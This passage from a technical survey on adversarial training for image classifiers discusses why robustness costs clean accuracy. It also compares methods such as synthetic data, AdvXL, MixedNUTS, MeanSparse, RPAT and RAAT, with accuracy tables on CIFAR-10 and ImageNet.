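| Network and training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Robust, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, standard | 100.00 | 99.20 | 59.83 |
| Smaller, TRADES, β = 6 | 97.50 | 97.54 | 93.68 |
| Larger, standard | 100.00 | 99.51 | 86.01 |
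| Larger, TRADES, β = 6 | 99.61 | 99.59 | 98.73 |

The smaller network lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy and could no longer fit its training images, while the larger one lost none, as we would expect if the smaller network lacked capacity. On CIFAR-10, however, the PGD-trained network fitted its training images almost perfectly. Raghunathan and colleagues similarly argue against the complexity explanation by noting that deep networks can fit even random labels. But fitting 50,000 images doesn't prove that a network can represent a boundary that is right for all images.

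Larger XCiT models still lost accuracy on ImageNet with adversarial training, though all three sizes may have been too small. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) cite theory in which a classifier needs more parameters as its output becomes less sensitive to changes in its input.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest how robustness could use up a network's capacity. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if it stores them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Few features are active on an ordinary image, so they interfere little. An attack can slightly activate many features at once, so that their interference adds up. If adversarial training has to reduce the overlap, the network can store fewer features, and its clean accuracy may fall.

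In small models that compressed 100 features into 20 units, adversarial training reduced the overlap between features. Gorton and Lewis found indirect signs of the same effect in robust ResNet-18 networks. A separate model that breaks a network's activations into individual features reconstructed the activations more accurately when the network was more robust. They did not test whether the reduced overlap causes the loss of clean accuracy.

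### When the altered image belongs to another class

The usual definition of robust accuracy assumes that no permitted change to an image alters its true class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), by Tramèr and colleagues, contrasts two kinds of error. A classifier can be too sensitive and change its answer when the class hasn't changed, or too invariant and keep its answer when the class has changed. Training against changes within a fixed radius reduces sensitivity errors but may add invariance errors.

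In the earlier toy example, where an "image" is a single brightness value, suppose that every image below 0.52 is truly a cat and every image above it is a dog. Suppose also that 1,000 images include 30 cats within one attack radius of this boundary, 10 dogs within one radius, and 10 more dogs between one and two radii away. A classifier with its threshold at exactly 0.52 makes no errors on unaltered images. Under attack, it fails on the 30 cats and 10 dogs within one radius, a total of 40 images.

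Moving the threshold up by one radius protects all the cats, but it misclassifies the nearest 10 dogs even without an attack and leaves the next 10 vulnerable. Robust accuracy rises from 96% to 98%, and clean accuracy falls from 100% to 99%. There is a trade-off under this definition, but the classifier gains robust accuracy by labeling some dogs as cats.

The construction of Tsipras and colleagues shares this property. After the attack, an image with label +1 typically has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average −0.03. Among unaltered images with these values, label −1 is more than three million times as common as label +1. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) therefore argues that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples, which must still belong to their original class.

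Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the label describes. If it describes the altered input, −1 is the correct answer. If it describes the object in front of the camera, which is usually what matters in security applications, −1 is a mistake, because a slight change to the pixels doesn't change the object.

Pang and colleagues (2022) propose a definition of robustness that doesn't conflict with accuracy. It compares the classifier's probabilities for an altered image with the true probabilities for that same image, whereas the usual definition uses the original image's label. Under the new definition, a classifier that outputs the true probabilities for every image has no error on either original or altered images. In practice, datasets don't contain true probabilities for altered images, so training has to approximate them.

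It is unclear how much this matters at the usual radii. Tsipras and colleagues say that an ℓ∞ radius of 0.125 on CIFAR-10, about 32/255, would allow an attack to change the true class. The usual radius of 8/255 is a quarter of that. Images that are already ambiguous could still cross a class boundary at 8/255. The distances between dataset images can't rule this out, because the altered image need not resemble anything in the dataset.

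### How far a robust boundary moves

The threshold in the toy example moved by one attack radius. Morris and colleagues prove a general limit on such movement for two classes. They compare the classifier that has the lowest possible error under attack with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the highest possible clean accuracy.

Their measure, geometric accuracy, is the Hausdorff distance between the regions that two classifiers assign to class 1, measured within a bounded part of the input space. This is the largest distance from a point in either region to the nearest point in the other.

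For a boundary without corners, the distance is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. A one-dimensional example shows why. Let class 1 lie mostly to the left of zero and class 0 mostly to the right, with densities near zero of $1-2x$ and $1+x$. They are equal at $x = 0$, so the Bayes-optimal threshold is there. Under attack, moving a threshold $T$ slightly to the right protects class-1 points at $T-\varepsilon$ and exposes class-0 points at $T+\varepsilon$. The best threshold balances the two:

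$$1 - 2(T-\varepsilon) = 1 + (T+\varepsilon)$$

This gives $T = \varepsilon/3$, so the boundary moves by a third of the radius. If both densities changed at the same rate, the boundary wouldn't move.

If the Bayes-optimal boundary has corners, the limit is a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In two dimensions, an attack exposes a strip of width $\varepsilon$ along the boundary, so shortening the boundary reduces the robust error. Cutting off a corner of size $D$ shortens the boundary by about $D$, which reduces the error by about $\varepsilon D$. It also mislabels an area of about $D^2$, where the densities differ by about $D$, which adds about $D^3$ to the error. Cutting therefore lowers the total error until $D^3$ reaches $\varepsilon D$, which happens at $D \approx \sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

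The proof requires that images can occur throughout the space and that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other with distance from the boundary. Yang and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that an empty gap separates the classes. With such a gap, many boundaries have the same clean accuracy, so no unique Bayes-optimal boundary exists for comparison.

A small geometric distance between two classifiers doesn't guarantee a small loss of clean accuracy, because in high dimensions many images can lie close to a boundary. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, the robust classifier uses only the strong feature. Nearly every point on which it disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier is within 0.06 of the Bayes-optimal boundary, because shifting all the weak features by that much reverses the sign of their average. Even so, the two classifiers differ in clean accuracy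 by about 5 points. The example doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem, because its strong feature has only two values.

The constants also limit how far the result applies to photographs. In the smooth case, the constant typically grows in proportion to the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the number of input values times the radius is about 96, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. Unless the remaining factor is below about 0.01, every boundary satisfies the limit.

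Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite data, but it requires at least $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$ samples, ignoring constants, which for CIFAR-10 images is a number with more than 6,900 digits. The theorem also assumes an exact solution over all possible decision regions, while adversarial training uses an approximate attack, a particular network and an optimizer that may stop at a different solution. The theorem shows that, for two classes meeting these conditions, the best robust boundary approaches the Bayes-optimal one as the radius shrinks, but it does not establish how much accuracy a trained network must lose.

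### What each explanation predicts

More than one of these explanations can be true, since a network may lack data at one perturbation radius and some images may be ambiguous at a larger one. The table shows what each explanation predicts when one factor alone changes. "Loss" means loss of clean accuracy unless otherwise noted.

| Explanation | More training data | A larger network | A smaller radius |
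|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy depends on fragile features | Loss remains | Loss remains | Loss shrinks, and ends once attacks can't reverse those features |
| The radius crosses true class boundaries | Loss remains | Loss remains | Loss ends once the radius no longer crosses them |
| Classes are separate, but training generalizes poorly | Loss shrinks and could vanish | No clear prediction | No inherent loss below half the distance between classes |
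| Robust learning needs more images | Robust accuracy rises | No help, because the limit applies to every classifier | The number of images needed falls with the square of the radius |
| Altered images add correct but incomplete information | Loss eventually shrinks to zero | Loss can persist | No general prediction |
| A robust classifier must be more complex | Loss remains if the network is too simple | Loss shrinks | A simpler network may be enough |
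| Robustness reduces superposition | No clear prediction | Loss shrinks | Loss shrinks if less overlap has to go |
| The best robust boundary differs from the Bayes-optimal one | A difference can remain | No help, because the theory already allows any boundary | The limit on the difference shrinks with ε or √ε |

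## Methods that reduce the loss of clean accuracy

If robust networks lose clean accuracy because they have too few training images or parameters, adding more should recover some of it. Other methods combine or alter trained networks, or change the training loss. Some of them raise robust accuracy without changing clean accuracy. These can also reduce the loss of clean accuracy, because one can then train with a smaller radius or a lower $\beta$ and keep the same robustness as before.

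### Unlabelled images

In the example based on Schmidt and colleagues' model, one labelled image was enough for high clean accuracy, but high robust accuracy required five. People don't need to label the additional images, because a classifier built from one labelled image can label five new ones, with about a 98% chance that all five labels are right. Averaging those five images then gives nearly the same robust classifier as using five images labelled by people.

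*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a general version of this result by Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in which one labelled image and a number of unlabelled images proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ are enough for high robust accuracy. It also credits Carmon and colleagues (2019) with the underlying idea that robustness depends on whether a prediction stays the same near an image, and that learning this shouldn't inherently require a label.

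For photographs, a standard classifier labels the extra images, and adversarial training then uses both these and the original images. This added 6.5 points to the best robust accuracy in the CIFAR-10 runs of Rice and colleagues. The method requires a longer training run and a large collection of images that resemble the dataset.

### Images from diffusion models

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. After training on CIFAR-10, it can supply millions of new images without anyone collecting photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Wang and colleagues (2023) used 50 million of these images and reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

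The quality of the generated images matters. Researchers measure it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. Images from one generator that Bartoldson and colleagues used had an FID of 35.54 with five denoising steps and 1.82 with 20.

Synthetic images can also raise robust accuracy at the expense of clean accuracy, as they did for the XCiT-S12 of Debenedetti and colleagues.

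Measuring the remaining loss of clean accuracy requires a standard model trained on the same extra data. Bunzel's comparisons don't ensure this, because they use published accuracies, such as 96.0% for a standard WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. If the robust version trains on 50 million additional images, the gap combines the harm from adversarial training with the benefit of the images. A standard network trained on those images might exceed 96.0%, and the true loss would then be larger than the measured gap.

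### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far more computation could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the test loss, which can be written as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{c}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{e}$$

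where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of images, and the fit determines the other letters. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second. Neither affects the third, which only better images can reduce, and even perfect images leave a loss of $E$. The loss here is the TRADES loss with $\beta = 5$, so it covers both unaltered and attacked images.

A related fit estimates how to divide computation between a larger network and more images. With good images (an FID of 1.76), ten times the computation should go into a network about 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images. With poor images (an FID of 35.54), the network should be about 5.4 times as large, with only 1.9 times as many images, because each additional image helps less.

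Bartoldson and colleagues followed such estimates to train a network a third the size of the 2023 model, and gained about 1 point of robust accuracy with the same training computation. Their best network, trained on 300 million synthetic images, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the 2023 model. Training it took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 current GPUs. The estimate extrapolates almost a billionfold beyond their largest run and assumes the same kind of network and training. They expect better architectures and algorithms to help.

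To explore what the ceiling might mean, the researchers showed people AutoAttack images that had fooled their best network. From this small test, they estimate that people would also score about 90% on attacked images, because roughly 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. For example, one altered photograph of a horse no longer looked like a horse to people. The network fails on about 26% of attacked images, so if people get all the others right, the 10% estimate implies that they fail on roughly two in five of the images that fool the network.

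This is evidence that perturbations within a radius of 8/255 can change the apparent class of some CIFAR-10 images, which the distances between dataset images couldn't rule out. Training on these perturbed images with their original labels teaches the network to assign labels that don't match what the images show, which could also lower clean accuracy.

However, the 10% depends on which network is attacked as well as on the radius. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that adversarial examples fool people more easily when they come from attacking a robust network. A network might also exceed human accuracy by detecting traces of the original class that people miss. The two estimates of 90% could agree partly by coincidence.

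### How AdvXL makes web-scale training affordable

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, took adversarial training from about a million ImageNet images to more than a billion images from the web. Their method, AdvXL, keeps the cost down by doing most of the training on small images with a weak attack:

1. Train for a long time on images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels or less, usually with one PGD step. A vision transformer then has a quarter as many patches to process as at 224 × 224.
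2. Train briefly at 224 × 224 with three PGD steps.

They tested each way of reducing computation with a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet at radius 4/255. Using small images in the first stage cut that stage's computation by 75%, but lowered clean accuracy from 75.5% to 73.0% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, the network would have reached only 68.5% clean accuracy and 39.3% under PGD.

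The weak attack in the first stage didn't reduce robustness. With three attack steps instead of one, robust accuracy was again 52.5%, but clean accuracy was 1.2 points lower and the first stage took twice the computation. A strong attack therefore seems to matter mostly near the end of training, at least in this set-up.

Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses a text encoder from CLIP, a system that represents images and captions as vectors in a common space. The image network learns to place each image close to its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch, while the attack alters the image to have the opposite effect. The text encoder stays fixed, and its encodings of the class names serve as the classification weights.

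The table shows how accuracy increased with larger networks, more data and longer training. Robust accuracy is measured under 20-step PGD, and the third column gives computation relative to the first row.

| Network | Data | Computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 1 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 3.4 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | + ImageNet-21k | 3.4 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
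| ViT-L/16 | + ImageNet-21k, longer training | 6.8 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | + LAION-400M | 18 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | + DataComp-1B | 77 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

The step from the second row to the third is the only one that changes just the data. Adding about 12 million images, with the same amount of training, raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.4 points. The larger gains in the lower rows also required more computation.

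The largest network, a ViT-g/14 with a billion parameters, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack. The best earlier model, a Swin-L, had 78.9% and 59.6%. AdvXL used about 12 times as much computation as the Swin-L. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that training with full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have required about 250 times as much.

They report no standard model trained on the same data, so the remaining loss of clean accuracy is unknown. Whether there appears to be a loss depends on the standard model used for comparison. On unaltered images, the ViT-g/14 is 1.8 points more accurate than Liu and colleagues' standard ConvNeXt-T, which was trained only on ImageNet. But it is 7.1 points less accurate than CoCa, the best standard model in Bunzel's data, which, like the ViT-g/14, had a very large training set.

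ConvNeXt did slightly better than the vision transformer at small scale but worse at large scale. On ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B reached 54.2% robust accuracy and ViT-B/16 reached 52.5%. With LAION-400M, ConvNeXt-L reached 58.5% and ViT-L/16 reached 62.2%. The ConvNeXt-B run apparently started from random weights and used MixUp, CutMix and RandAugment, a combination that made ConvNeXt-T collapse in other recipes. The larger network or the small images may have prevented a collapse.

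### Mixing a robust and a standard network

*MixedNUTS* (2024) describes a way to combine the class probabilities of a robust classifier and an accurate standard one without new training. The robust classifier needs more than half the weight, because an attack can make the standard one almost certain of a wrong class.

Suppose a mixture weights the robust classifier's probabilities by 0.6 and the standard classifier's by 0.4. On an unaltered photograph of a cat, the standard classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, but the robust one gives it only 0.45 and gives "dog" a higher probability. The mixture gives "cat" $0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.45 = 0.65$, which corrects the robust classifier's mistake. Under attack, the standard classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0 and the robust one 0.80. The mixture gives it only 0.48, so the attack succeeds.

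Doubling the robust classifier's logits changes its probability for "cat" from 0.80 to 0.94 under attack and from 0.45 to 0.40 without an attack. The mixture now gives "cat" 0.56 under attack and 0.62 without one, so it is right both times. Doubling the logits works when the robust classifier is more confident in its correct answers than in its mistakes. MixedNUTS increases that difference in confidence with a nonlinear change to the logits, and it uses a grid search to choose the three settings for this change.

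On CIFAR-10, the mixture has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. An earlier version, which used an extra network to set the mixing weight, had 95.23% and 68.06%. Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with the smallest CIFAR-10 gap in VanillaBench, but that gap corresponds to the earlier version's clean accuracy of 95.23%.

The main drawback is that the mixture runs two networks on every image. The CIFAR-10 mixture has 499.5 million parameters, compared with 267 million for a WideResNet-70-16. The standard classifiers are also pre-trained on large datasets, so part of the gain in clean accuracy comes from additional data.

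### Suppressing small variations in the features

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, alter a robust network after training instead of adding a second one:

1. Freeze the weights and run all the training images through the network once. Record the mean and standard deviation of each channel just before every activation function.
2. Insert an operation there that replaces any value close to the channel's mean with the mean itself. "Close" means within $\alpha$ standard deviations, with the same $\alpha$ for the whole network.
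3. Try several values of $\alpha$ and keep the one that gives the highest robust accuracy without reducing clean accuracy.

If a channel has mean 2, standard deviation 1 and $\alpha = 0.2$, every value between 1.8 and 2.2 becomes 2. An attack that moves a value from 1.9 to 2.1 then has no effect on the next layer. Amini and colleagues argue that ordinary images lose almost nothing, because values near the mean are too common to carry much information about the class. However, the operation magnifies an attack near the threshold, where moving a value from 2.19 to 2.21 changes the output from 2 to 2.21.

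The table shows how MixedNUTS and MeanSparse change clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. The starting models are the RobustBench leaders before MeanSparse. MixedNUTS also took its robust classifiers from the top of RobustBench, so it presumably used the same models here.

| Dataset | Robust network alone | MixedNUTS | MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | about 75 / 42.67 | 83.08 / 41.80 | 75.13 / 44.78 |
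| ImageNet | 78.9 / 59.56 | 81.48 / 58.50 | 78.80 / 62.12 |

MixedNUTS raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy by about a point. MeanSparse has almost no effect on clean accuracy but raises robust accuracy by 2.1 and 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. The search for $\alpha$ could slightly overstate these gains if it used the test images.

AutoAttack is a weaker test of these methods than of ordinary adversarial training, because neither network was adversarially trained in its final form. An attack designed for MixedNUTS could concentrate on images that the robust classifier labels correctly but with low confidence, since the standard classifier can most easily change the combined prediction on those images.

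Wherever MeanSparse replaces a value with the mean, the gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues note that this hinders training with the operation in place, but it can also cause gradient masking. A fairer test would keep the operation when computing the prediction but ignore it when computing the gradient.

Square Attack gives some protection against a false result, but a single run can miss adversarial examples, as it did on the Xiao model. MeanSparse's gains are small enough that a slightly weakened attack could produce them, and the AutoAttack scores alone can't rule this out.

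### RPAT: a steady change from image to adversarial example

Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT) changes only the training loss. To motivate it, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, compared a PGD-trained ResNet-18's logits for each CIFAR-10 image before and after an attack. The logits changed less when the attack succeeded than when it failed, whereas in a standard network they changed more when it succeeded.

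They conclude that adversarial training already makes the logits too stable on the difficult images, and that the decision boundary is in the wrong place. But the measurement may have a simpler explanation. An image close to the boundary needs only a small change in its logits to cross it, and some of the "successes" are images the network misclassified before the attack. A small change therefore doesn't prove that the network has learned these images well.

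RPAT asks the logits to change at a steady rate between the original image and the adversarial example:

1. Create an adversarial example $x'$ from the image $x$ as in PGD training.
2. Take the image halfway between them, $\tilde{x}$.
3. Compute the logits $z$ for all three images.
4. Penalize the squared difference between the change over the first half, $z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)$, and the change over the second half, $z(x') - z(\tilde{x})$, after dividing both by 0.5.
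5. Add this penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss on $x'$ and update the weights.

Suppose the correct logit is 6 for the original image, 5 at the halfway point and 2 for the adversarial example. The two changes are −1 and −3. Dividing each by one half gives −2 and −6, so this logit contributes a squared difference of 16. If the halfway logit were 4, the penalty would be zero, although the attack would lower the logit just as far. TRADES would still penalize the resulting change in the prediction. RPAT is closer to GradAlign than to TRADES, since RPAT and GradAlign both favour a locally linear network.

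The extra images require two more forward and backward passes per update. With a ten-step attack, this adds about 18% to the 11 passes of PGD training.

### Robust Alignment: weaker attacks near the boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues experimented with boundary images, which they defined as those that the network classifies correctly but that an attack with a radius of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual, can make it misclassify. Changing the strength of the training attack on these images hardly affected robust accuracy, but a suitable strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

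Their method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), uses this result as follows:

1. Attack each training image at a tenth of the radius. If the network now misclassifies it, use this weakly altered image for the cross-entropy loss. Otherwise, use an image attacked at the full radius.
2. Make two versions of the image with random crops and flips, and attack both at the full radius.
3. Blend the two attacked versions in a random proportion and compute the network's prediction for the blend.
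4. Blend the predictions for the two unattacked versions in the same proportion. Penalize the difference between this and the prediction from step 3, but only if the network classifies the original image correctly.
5. Add the penalty to the cross-entropy loss and update the weights.

If the network gives "cat" 0.9 for one unattacked version and 0.7 for the other, an equal blend of the attacked versions should get 0.8. The penalty is therefore lower when an attack doesn't change the predictions. This fits poorly with Robust Alignment's stated aim of letting the network's internal features change in step with the perturbation. The theorem that connects the penalty to this aim assumes a radius approaching zero.

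RAAT runs at least two full attacks and one weak attack on each image, so it takes more than twice as many attack steps as PGD training if the weak attack isn't shortened. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, with the spread between runs where available. Consistency training is an older method that penalizes differences between the predictions for two attacked versions of an image.

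| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92 ± 0.23 | 46.74 ± 0.37 |
| PGD with RPAT | 83.20 | 48.00 |
| TRADES | 79.67 ± 0.34 | 47.62 ± 0.17 |
| TRADES with RPAT | 80.02 | 47.47 |
| Consistency training | 83.42 ± 0.21 | 47.72 ± 0.22 |
| Consistency training with RPAT | 84.12 | 48.98 |
| RAAT | 83.69 ± 0.27 | 47.94 ± 0.25 |

If individual runs have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.25. RPAT's gains in robust accuracy over PGD and consistency training are then probably real, as is its gain in clean accuracy over consistency training. Its 0.28-point gain in clean accuracy over PGD could be chance, as could both changes to TRADES. RAAT clearly improves on PGD, but its lead over consistency training is only 0.27 points of clean accuracy and 0.22 of robust accuracy.

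### Gains over a stronger baseline

Both methods also have versions built on ReBAT, a training method that uses weight averaging and smaller cuts in the learning rate to limit robust overfitting. Wang and Liu call their version RPAT++. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | ReBAT | RPAT++ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 82.09 / 50.72 | 82.63 / 51.00 |
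| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 56.13 / 27.60 | 56.84 / 27.68 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.25 / 54.78 | 86.76 / 54.97 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 with CutMix | 86.66 / 55.64 | 87.57 / 55.79 |

In the first row, RPAT++ gains 0.54 points of clean accuracy and 0.28 of robust accuracy. With the same standard error of 0.25, the robust gain could easily be due to chance and the clean gain is borderline. But clean accuracy rises in all four rows, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, which is better evidence than any single row. Robust accuracy never rises by more than 0.3 points.

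The size of RPAT's clean gain is less certain than it appears in the table. In the same comparison with ReBAT, Wang, Ye and colleagues, who include both RPAT authors, list RPAT at 82.27% clean and 50.75% robust accuracy, only 0.18 and 0.03 points ahead. This may be a different version of the method. Their ReBAT-based version of RAAT has 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy, gains of 0.67 and 0.93 points over ReBAT, which are larger than the likely variation between runs.

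The ranking also depends on how one averages clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, distillation with weight averaging has 84.06% clean and 49.82% robust accuracy. Their arithmetic mean is 66.94%, slightly higher than RPAT++'s 66.82%. But RPAT++ has a higher harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower accuracy.

### What each method requires

The table compares what the methods require and how much they change accuracy, in percentage points. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, except in the first row, which uses 20-step PGD.

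| Method | Requires | Compared with | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More labelled images | about 12 million images | the same ViT-L/16 on ImageNet alone | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | over a billion captioned images, 12 times the computation | Swin-L on ImageNet | +5.0 | +11.4 |
| MixedNUTS | a second network for every prediction | probably the same robust network on ImageNet | +2.6 | −1.1 |
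| MeanSparse | a trained robust network and a search for one setting | the same network on ImageNet | −0.1 | +2.6 |
| RPAT | a new loss, about 18% more passes | PGD, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| RAAT | a new loss, at least twice the full attacks | PGD, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | +0.8 | +1.2 |

The new losses are the easiest to adopt, but they recover little of the lost clean accuracy. Bunzel lists a clean accuracy of 93.02% for a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which is 10.1 points above the PGD-trained network. RAAT reduces that gap to 9.3 points. Someone who already has a robust network and has the compute to run another would gain more clean accuracy from mixing, provided the mixture stays robust against attacks designed for it.

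Some of these methods work together. The 73.71% CIFAR-10 network that Amini and colleagues improved appears to be the one that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images. Combining RPAT with consistency training gave higher clean and robust accuracy than either RPAT with PGD or consistency training alone.
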